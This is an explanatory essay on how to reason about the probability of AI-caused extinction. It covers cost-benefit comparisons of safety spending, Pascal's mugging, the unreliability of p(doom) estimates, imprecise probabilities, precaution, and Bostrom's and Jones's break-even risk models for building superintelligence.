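Safety spending might achieve nothing, because the technical problem could be too hard for any plausible budget or companies might solve it anyway for commercial reasons. Spending can also do harm. Research that makes AI systems more reliable might help companies deploy them sooner, and people who work on AI safety often suspect one another's projects of increasing the danger. In Jones's simulations, with randomly drawn parameters, the best amount to spend was zero in 33% of cases, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Correcting the units would raise that share.

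The usual reply is that doubt about whether an action works does not reduce its expected benefit to zero. Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of halving a 1% risk and otherwise does nothing. In expectation, it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points and saves 4 million lives. This is a good answer to someone who says success is uncertain, but not to someone who thinks the programme is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, because then the expected benefit could be zero. A high p(doom) doesn't answer this objection either. Some people put the probability at 90% because they think nothing anyone is trying will work, and they may have less reason to fund the work than someone at 5% who thinks the problem is solvable.

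Even if a programme passes a cost-benefit test, the same money might do more good elsewhere. At its minimum effectiveness, Shulman and Thornley's package would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000. So anyone who counts only people alive today and wants to save as many as possible should buy nets, unless the package is at least twenty times as effective as that minimum.

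For AI alone, the comparison depends on p(doom). A forum *Summary* of a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen gives her estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. She assumes a risk of 0.1% over the next hundred years and guesses that the money would remove a hundredth of it. A donation of $10,000 would then lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion and save 0.8 of a life in expectation, compared with 2.5 lives if it went to nets. If the risk were 1%, the same donation to AI safety would save 8 lives. On these assumptions, the two uses of the money would save the same number of lives at a risk of about 0.3%.

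Someone whose estimate is 0.1% could therefore consistently want the government to fund AI safety while giving her own money to a malaria charity. The government is choosing between AI safety and road safety for its own citizens, whereas she can help anyone in the world. Kosonen adds that if future people count, and humanity's survival would allow more than 25 billion of them to live, donating to AI safety does more good than donating malaria nets, even at 0.1%.

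### How much the future is worth

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised longtermist calculations in several papers, argues that such estimates of the future are inflated. One of his objections is that they treat surviving a single danger as if it secured everything afterwards. Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the whole future is

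v × (1 − r) / r

If the existential risk is 10% per century, the expected value of the future is nine centuries' worth of value. If people remove this century's risk completely but later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the expected value rises to ten centuries, a gain of one. At a risk of 1% per century, it rises from 99 centuries to 100, which is the same gain. People who think the danger is high now and will remain high therefore can't also claim that getting through this century would secure trillions of lives.

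Thorstad also objects to the population figures. Large estimates tend to assume that the population will stay near the maximum that Earth, or space, could support, but birth rates may keep it far lower.

Defenders of the large estimates reply that the risk may not stay constant. They think humanity could be passing through a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to manage it. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a 10% risk now would be worth 100 centuries. The reply is coherent, but it replaces one assumption about the distant future with another, and there is little evidence for either. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from building superintelligence for the first time has more reason to expect the risk to fall than someone who thinks each new technology will be as dangerous as the last.

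Thorstad's objections do not undermine Shulman and Thornley's calculation. About 80% of the benefits in the calculation go to Americans who are already alive, and those benefits alone, $517 billion, exceed the $400 billion cost. The objections do matter for Kosonen's reply about mosquito nets, and for any argument in which the number of future people makes up for a very small probability.

### Pascal's mugging

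Critics often call concern about AI a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone persuades another person to make a sacrifice by promising to prevent something so bad that its probability hardly matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in a 2007 blog post, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue with the philosopher Blaise Pascal.

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its value the next day. Pascal refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, Pascal sensibly finds it harder to believe, because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can grant any finite amount of happiness. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to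 Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose one. He hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

Whatever probability Pascal had given, the mugger could have offset it by promising a larger reward. Anyone willing to promise enough can therefore exploit a person who reasons this way.

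Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that Pascal's mugging can work without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will wipe out humanity unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery also makes the only vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant thinks the chance that this is true is one in a quadrillion, but 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects, much as Thorstad would, that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. Even if the chance of that is 99%, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation. The stranger then points out that every choice, even where to buy groceries, slightly changes the risk of extinction, so from now on the man can consider nothing else when he makes a choice.

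The simplest defence against Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, as Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The idea is old, and its supporters have chosen very different thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, although he thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person. Even that threshold is high enough for Pascal to dismiss the mugger's promise and keep his wallet.

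A p(doom) of 1% is far above all three limits. Of the well-known estimates, only LeCun's, which is below 0.01%, falls under Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk.

Ignoring small probabilities also has serious problems. The most relevant is that a person can make almost any risk look negligible by dividing it finely enough. A 1% chance of extinction this century averages about 1 in 3.7 million per day, so someone who applied Condorcet's limit to each day separately would ignore the whole risk. The same thing happens when the chance of preventing a disaster is divided among people. In an example Kosonen uses, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody launches and everyone dies, although launching all the systems would almost certainly have worked.

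One repair is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. This solves the problem of slicing time, because extinction keeps its place in the ranking however many dates its probability is divided between. Kosonen argues that extinction would not fall at either ignored end, because the future has a real chance of being better than extinction and a real chance of containing enough suffering to be worse.

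Other philosophers think that refusing to let tiny probabilities outweigh modest certainties causes worse problems than it solves. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, describes a devil who visits someone with one year to live. He offers her a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. She accepts. He then offers ten times as many years for a chance of success only about 0.1% lower, and keeps making similar offers. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them her chance of living at all is below 1 in a billion trillion. To avoid this, she has to turn down one of the trades, and it is hard to say which. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, weighs difficulties of this kind and concludes that it is better to accept that a tiny chance of something good enough can outweigh a modest good that is guaranteed.

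Other positions are more cautious. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probabilities of very improbable events, so it is sometimes reasonable to round those probabilities down to zero. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theories to a physical theory that works well for ordinary objects but fails at extremely small masses and extreme speeds. If he is right, people can keep multiplying probabilities by losses in ordinary cases without knowing how to respond to the mugger.

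### Why 1% is not tiny

Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks as small as one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots still train in simulators for a failure that most of them will never see. The chance that an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity will hit the Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and astronomers still look for such asteroids.

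A 1% chance of extinction is at least 10,000 times the asteroid risk. Lewis accepts that a lower probability makes a precaution less worthwhile, and that some precautions will cost too much to be justified. But he argues that we should decide this by weighing their costs against their expected benefits, rather than dismissing them as Pascal's mugging.

However, *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that wearing a seatbelt looks like a response to a one-in-a-million risk only when one considers a single journey. Over a lifetime of driving, the risk is closer to 1 in 100, and people wear seatbelts as a habit that protects them against the larger risk. Pilots' training likewise covers millions of flights. His examples therefore support taking a 1% risk seriously, but they do not prove that people should make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

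### One person's chance of making a difference

People who defend AI safety against the charge that it is a Pascal's mugging usually say that p(doom) is too high for the comparison to apply. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) says he thinks this reply is mistaken. He and Shulman have also argued together for government spending.

He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that he can do it. The stranger replies that this can't be a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. He is right about the probability, but it gives you no reason to pay him, because the chance that paying will change the outcome is tiny however the coin is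 weighted.

The example shows that a high p(doom) is not enough to justify a sacrifice, and that a sacrifice can be sensible even when p(doom) is low if the action is likely enough to remove the risk.

Thornley does not conclude that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, because he thinks an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to matter. His reasons are that the situation is still open and that nearly everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This argument is weak as it stands, because nearly everyone is equally close to the people who decide on nuclear war, and most have no measurable influence on it.

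It is better to estimate one person's chance from what a group could achieve. If 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which is at Lewis's limit and saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A donor who gives $10,000, on Kosonen's figures, changes the risk by 1 in 10 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would tell the donor to ignore a chance that small, while Monton would not. If the group could lower the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each career would change it by one in a billion and save eight lives in expectation. That might still be a good use of a career, but the case for it would depend much more on trusting very small probabilities.

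One commenter on Thornley's post replied that the argument is usually about what societies should do. If the question is whether the United States should regulate AI companies, the relevant probability is the chance that regulation would prevent a catastrophe. That chance could be a large fraction of the total risk, because a government can change what companies do. Thornley agreed that the premise is safe enough in that case, but he had mostly heard the argument from individuals worried that a Pascal's mugging was pushing them into a career.

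Another reply to the post was that small contributions can add up to a large one, as they do in the asteroid example, so it would be absurd for everyone to refuse. But a commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper asked why this gives any one person a reason to contribute. Someone who judges an action only by its consequences has to compare the options open to her. She can't choose what thousands of other people do, so the probability that they would succeed together is not a consequence of her choice.

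This is a difficulty for people who want to ignore small probabilities and still join in collective efforts. They need some reason to treat their own action as part of what the group does, such as a rule that everyone in their position should follow. People who multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake don't need such a reason. They value a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people at 8,000 lives whether or not anyone else takes part, provided that one in a million is a fair estimate of the difference they would make.

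## When the probability itself cannot be trusted

Weighing a precaution's downsides against the expected loss it removes requires a probability that someone has good reason to believe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has one for extinction caused by AI. They say that the estimates are guesses, and that governments should not use guesses to justify restricting what people do. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't say that the risk is zero.

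One argument against basing policy on these probabilities starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from publishing its model therefore has to explain why. If its reason is a forecaster's 10% probability of doom, the forecaster has to explain how they arrived at that number.

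### The case against the numbers

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accident records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

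A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their size increases, so they can estimate the chance of a large one. No comparable theory relates the abilities of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The median estimate among "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons these people gave and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might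 offer.

If a forecaster can't explain her probability of extinction, her record on elections does little to support it. Scoring methods also barely penalise people who exaggerate the probability of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

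That figure applies when the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A long enough tournament could therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks. It could not show that skill at predicting dam failures, for example, carries over to AI, so the lack of comparable cases is the more serious problem.

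Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to join the AI safety community, where a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for debate, but it is no reason to think the true risk is lower than estimated.

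In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he refused to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers after reading the questions. Some of them told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their answers. That second complaint applies to every question, including the one behind the 5% median, which didn't assume such a machine would be built. The survey can still show whether researchers are concerned without measuring the danger itself, and Katja Grace, who co-led it, replied that this is important to know.

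Shendruk makes the same case against Hubinger's 10%, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the number sounds scientific but rests only on his reputation, and that averaging it with other people's hunches just produces another hunch. She is right that averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. She is less convincing when she points out that religions have wrongly predicted the end for thousands of years. Anyone alive to check a prediction of human extinction will find that it hasn't come true, however dangerous the period was. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. That distraction might be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely.

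### Deciding without a number

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". These are probability judgements expressed in words that people interpret very differently. One reader of their essay commented that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

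Using numbers also makes mistakes easier to notice, as one of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. In the example, a person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe already gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times her total. She would probably never have noticed this if she had called the attack "unlikely" and the catastrophe "negligible".

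Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also points out that the site's forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% to 70% in the two months before it happened. That is good evidence that forecasting works for wars, but it doesn't answer the objection that extinction is too different from a war for the skill to carry over.

A government that refuses to state a probability may still act as if it had one. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 is worth $10 billion, so a government that turns down a $10 billion measure that would halve the risk is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 32,000, whether or not it believes that. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) points out that someone could also infer probabilities from the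 choices his two Labradors make, which doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds. But the government still has to choose, and working out the implied figure lets people ask whether they would defend it.

### Which way ignorance pushes an estimate

Some people conclude that AI will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. The blogger Scott Alexander named this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to the economist Tyler Cowen. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes a milder version, in which Alice gives a high p(doom) and Bob tells her to lower it because people are bad at predicting new technologies. The essay argues that they may agree about how unpredictable the future is but disagree about what happens by default. Uncertainty supports Bob if AI goes well unless something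 unusual goes wrong, but it supports Alice if AI goes badly unless people succeed at something difficult.

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of doom at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 90%. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that their whole way of reasoning is mistaken, and without that reasoning each would put the probability of doom at 10%.

Sceptic: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

Pessimist: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

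The same doubt multiplies the sceptic's estimate by eleven but lowers the pessimist's by less than a tenth. To keep her estimate below 0.2%, the sceptic would have to be about 99% sure of her reasoning, which is hard to justify if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a reliable theory.

But the result depends on the 10% they fall back on. A sceptic who falls back on the record of new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, might say 0.1% again. A pessimist who agrees with Alice might fall back on 90%. If either has already allowed for being wrong, doing so again would count the same doubt twice. Allowing for error therefore moves an estimate towards what the person would think without her main argument, which can raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

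A probability of 50% is not a neutral starting point either. The principle of insufficient reason treats outcomes as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. It gives extinction 50% if the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, but 25% if they are extinction, permanent disempowerment, stagnation and flourishing. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary".

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and counting the rest as ignorance. An estimate of 25% could come from someone with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or from someone with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, since her evidence also splits one to three. New evidence could easily change the second person's mind. Lohn suggests that so much ignorance might justify more aggressive policy,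 because it leaves catastrophe almost entirely plausible. But if people know equally little about whether AI will end all disease, that outcome is just as plausible. Lohn also admits that he is still trying to quantify the unknowable.

### A range from 0.1% to 20%

An imprecise credence represents a person's opinion as a range of probabilities, because the evidence doesn't support a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise estimate. A range from 0 to 100% would stay the same whatever the person observed, so the range must be narrower if evidence is to change it. For example, if her range were 0.1% to 20% and she learned something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, her new range would be 1% to 71%.

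Suppose a government puts the risk somewhere in this range of 0.1% to 20% and values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion, the low figure used earlier. It is considering two measures. One costs $10 billion and removes a twentieth of the risk. The other costs $10 trillion and removes half of the risk, so it breaks even at a risk of 2%.

| Rule | Probability used | Cheap measure | Costly measure |
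|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10% (midpoint) | adopt: gains $5 trillion | adopt: gains $40 trillion |
| Expected value | 1.4% (geometric mean) | adopt: gains $0.7 trillion | reject: loses $3 trillion |
| Worst case | 20% | adopt: gains $10 trillion | adopt: gains $90 trillion |
| Whole range must agree | 0.1% to 20% | adopt: gains $40 billion to $10 trillion | no verdict: from a loss of $9.5 trillion to a gain of $90 trillion |

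Every rule favours the cheap measure. For the costly one, an expected-value calculation needs a single probability, and two reasonable ways of getting it from the range give opposite answers. One is the midpoint, the ordinary average of the two ends. The other is the geometric mean, which makes sense for estimates that differ by multiples and is 14 times the lower end and a fourteenth of the upper.

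*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) defines the other two rules. The worst-case rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected value across the range of probabilities. Here that means acting as if the risk were 20%. Adding one more pessimist to the committee could change the choice, but adding any number of sceptics would not. The rule can also pick an option that no member thinks best. In Troffaes's example, a coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads. The rule picks a guaranteed 2.35 over several bets, although at every probability in the range one of the bets has a higher expected payoff.

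Under the rule Troffaes calls maximality, one option ranks above another only if it does better at every probability in the range. The committee disagrees about the costly measure, so the rule permits the government to adopt or reject it. Adding a requirement that the government do nothing unless everyone agrees would favor whatever policy is already in place. If the costly measure were already in force, it would stay, because the committee would not agree to repeal it either.

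The philosopher Adam Elga raised another problem with judging choices one at a time. One bet wins $15 if a coin lands tails and loses $10 if it lands heads, and a second bet does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias may refuse each bet as it is offered, although taking both would guarantee her $5. Elga thought this counted against imprecise credences. Others reply that this is a problem for certain decision rules, and that a person can have good reason for an imprecise opinion even if no rule handles it perfectly.

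### When to plan for the worst

The precautionary principle is often put so loosely that it is hard to tell when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave it a more precise form, which Sunstein sets out. It uses the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, it seems sensible to take the second. Adapting conditions from John Rawls, he recommends this rule when:

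- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about what she could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the alternatives have outcomes that she could hardly accept;
- the threat is realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard p(doom), but Gardiner's case for precaution applies precisely when there are no reliable probabilities. If they are right that estimates of p(doom) are unreliable, AI meets his condition about probabilities. For anyone who accepts a range such as 0.1% to 20%, AI meets it only in part. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks that complete ignorance is rare.

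People could hardly accept extinction, but maximin favors the cautious option only if that option avoids it. If restricting AI could also end in extinction, perhaps because a more reckless developer built superintelligence first, then both options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them.

Hopster reports that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that a threat must be realistic. This requirement still depends on probability, because calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely. Price (2023) adds in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Surveys can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk, but they are of some use in judging whether the danger is realistic, because they show that many informed people don't regard it as a fantasy.

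The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world could afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A permanent ban therefore doesn't meet the condition, though measures that sacrifice very little do. A short pause falls in between, since it would delay most of the gains without giving them up. Sunstein also notes that the principle may be trivial, because people hardly need a rule telling them to avoid a catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing to do so.

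He also objects that precautions carry risks. Strict rules on genetically modified crops might deprive very poor people of cheap, nutritious food. A society that faced many possible catastrophes could spend everything it had on removing one of them, leaving nothing for serious hazards with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein still thinks worst-case reasoning has a place, and that it makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't require very large losses. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on his earlier "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue for regulating AI without conclusive evidence. His later essay supports some regulation on that basis, but not every restriction regardless of the losses it would cause.

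The precautionary principle, like the practice of ignoring tiny probabilities, is hard to apply when a large risk can be divided into small ones. The philosopher Vredenburgh points out that the principle may allow each release of a slightly more capable model but call for caution about the whole series. It doesn't specify whether to judge the releases individually or together, so two officials who agree about every probability could still reach opposite conclusions.

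*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) offers an alternative that gives extra weight to bad outcomes but still counts the cost of avoiding them. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. At a 1.4% risk of extinction, the 98.6% chance of survival gets a weight of 97.2%, which leaves extinction with 2.8%, about double its probability. Under this rule, the $10 trillion measure breaks even at a risk of about 1%, instead of 2% under ordinary expected value, so it would be worthwhile at 1.4% but not at 0.1%. Buchak thinks people may differ in how cautious they are for themselves, but that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

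### Finding out more before acting

If the probability is very uncertain, it may be better to do research before deciding. US regulatory guidance in force until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay also has costs. The value of the research depends on whether it could change the decision.

Suppose the government thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 20%, with equal chances, and a study could tell it which. If it adopts the costly measure now, its expected gain is

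0.5 × (−$9.5 trillion) + 0.5 × $90 trillion = $40.25 trillion

If it waits and adopts the measure only if the risk turns out to be 20%, its expected gain is

0.5 × $90 trillion = $45 trillion

The study is worth up to $4.75 trillion if waiting does no harm. But the measure might come too late if the government waits, and if the chance of that is above about 10.6%, acting now is better.

A more sceptical government might think there is only a 5% chance that the risk is 20%. It should not adopt the measure now, because doing so would lose it about $4.5 trillion in expectation. Waiting for the study would gain it about $4.5 trillion, because there is a small chance the study will show that the measure is needed. The study is therefore worth almost as much to this government as to the first, even though they disagree about what to do today. For the cheap measure, a study is worth nothing, because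 the measure pays for itself at either level of risk.

Real research is unlikely to give such a clear answer. Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds. Some of the most useful evidence may come only from building more capable systems, which could be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

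"Wait until we know more" can also be used to support opposite policies. A company may want the government to wait before regulating, while a supporter of a pause wants the company to wait before building. The case for a pause is that a legislature can end it, while extinction is permanent. But governments sometimes keep restrictions long after the reasons for them have gone, and a pause could also do permanent harm if people died because it delayed new medical treatments.

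## What level of risk would make building superintelligence worthwhile

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might be able to treat. Someone who takes a 5% risk of extinction seriously may therefore still want to build it, much as a patient may accept an operation that kills one person in twenty. Whether they should depends on the break-even risk. For a given set of values, this is the probability of catastrophe at which building superintelligence and not building it are equally good. Someone who thinks the actual risk is lower should prefer to build it.

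The break-even risk is the highest risk at which building superintelligence would still be worthwhile, so it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI actually is. Philosophers and economists have calculated values from about 0.001% to 97%. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about how much success would be worth and whose lives count.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. People who want to stop AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never.

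1. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Global life expectancy is roughly 73, and half the world's population is older than about 30.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. If the launch fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once.
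4. Launching therefore gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and not launching gives 40.
5. The two are equal when 1 − x = 40 / 1,400, or about 2.9%, so the break-even risk is about 97%.

If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the same steps would give a break-even risk of 33%. The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

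where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good as well as 20 years longer, the break-even risk would rise from 33% to 67%.

The x in this formula covers only extinction, so a reader whose p(doom) also includes permanent disempowerment can't compare it directly with 97%.

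The 97% figure also depends on assuming that a launch that doesn't kill everyone would certainly give people 1,400 years. If a safe superintelligence had only a 10% chance of extending life that far, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the average after a safe launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would fall to 77%. With a 1% chance, the break-even risk would be 25%.

Discounting matters too. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before it, a life of 1,400 years is worth much less than 35 times a life of 40. The formula then has 3% added to both death rates:

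1 − (0.07% + 3%) / (2.5% + 3%) = 44%

### When to launch

A patient may be able to wait for a better surgeon, though she might die first. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, while safety research removes a fixed fraction, g, of the remaining risk each year. The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r, which equals −ln(1 − g), is the speed of safety progress. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. For a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom reports the following delays. The risks in the last column follow from his formula.

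| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The pattern makes sense if we compare what people lose and gain by waiting one more year. About 2.5% of them die during the year, and each loses a 50% chance of a very long life, so waiting lowers the average person's chance by about 1.25 percentage points. If research during that year removes a tenth of the risk, it raises the chance by about 5 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If it removes only a hundredth, the gain is half a point, and launching at once is better for them.

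Very fast progress in reducing risk also favours an early launch, because after a few years there is little risk left to remove. Moderate progress justifies the longest delays, but for a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 9.6 years.

The best delay also depends on the starting risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best delay is 8 months for a starting risk of 20% and nearly 14 years for one of 80%. At a starting risk of 5% or less, launching immediately is best.

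Bostrom also tries a version in which people are averse to gambling with their lives, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This lengthens most delays, but usually not by much.

The result changes more when he assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year or less after that. The best pause is then about 1.3 years, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work underground.

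### Economic growth as the prize

Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mostly in years of life, whereas Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with money. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, but with a one-off chance of killing everyone when people first use it. The break-even risk depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, but if it is 2 or 3, the gains shrink so fast that wellbeing has an upper limit.

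| γ | Break-even risk with faster growth only | Break-even risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year. If γ is 2, wellbeing today is 6 and cannot exceed 7, so even infinite consumption could improve a person's life by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement. The break-even risk for infinite consumption starting tomorrow is therefore 7.1%.

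Longer life raises the break-even risk much more. In the right-hand column, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, Bostrom's formula gives a break-even risk of 25% for this change alone:

1 − (0.5% + 1%) / (1% + 1%) = 25%

When γ is 3, nearly all of the 26.5% acceptable risk comes from longer lives rather than greater wealth. Jones and Bostrom disagree less than the gap between 1.9% and 97% suggests. Both models imply that it can be reasonable to risk extinction for much longer lives, and Jones's also implies that it is seldom reasonable to do so for wealth alone.

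In a simpler model, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction continues for as long as people use the AI. If γ is 1 and the risk is 1% a year, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is never to use it. People whose values put them close to a break-even point therefore have good reason to argue about whether the annual risk is 1% or 2%.

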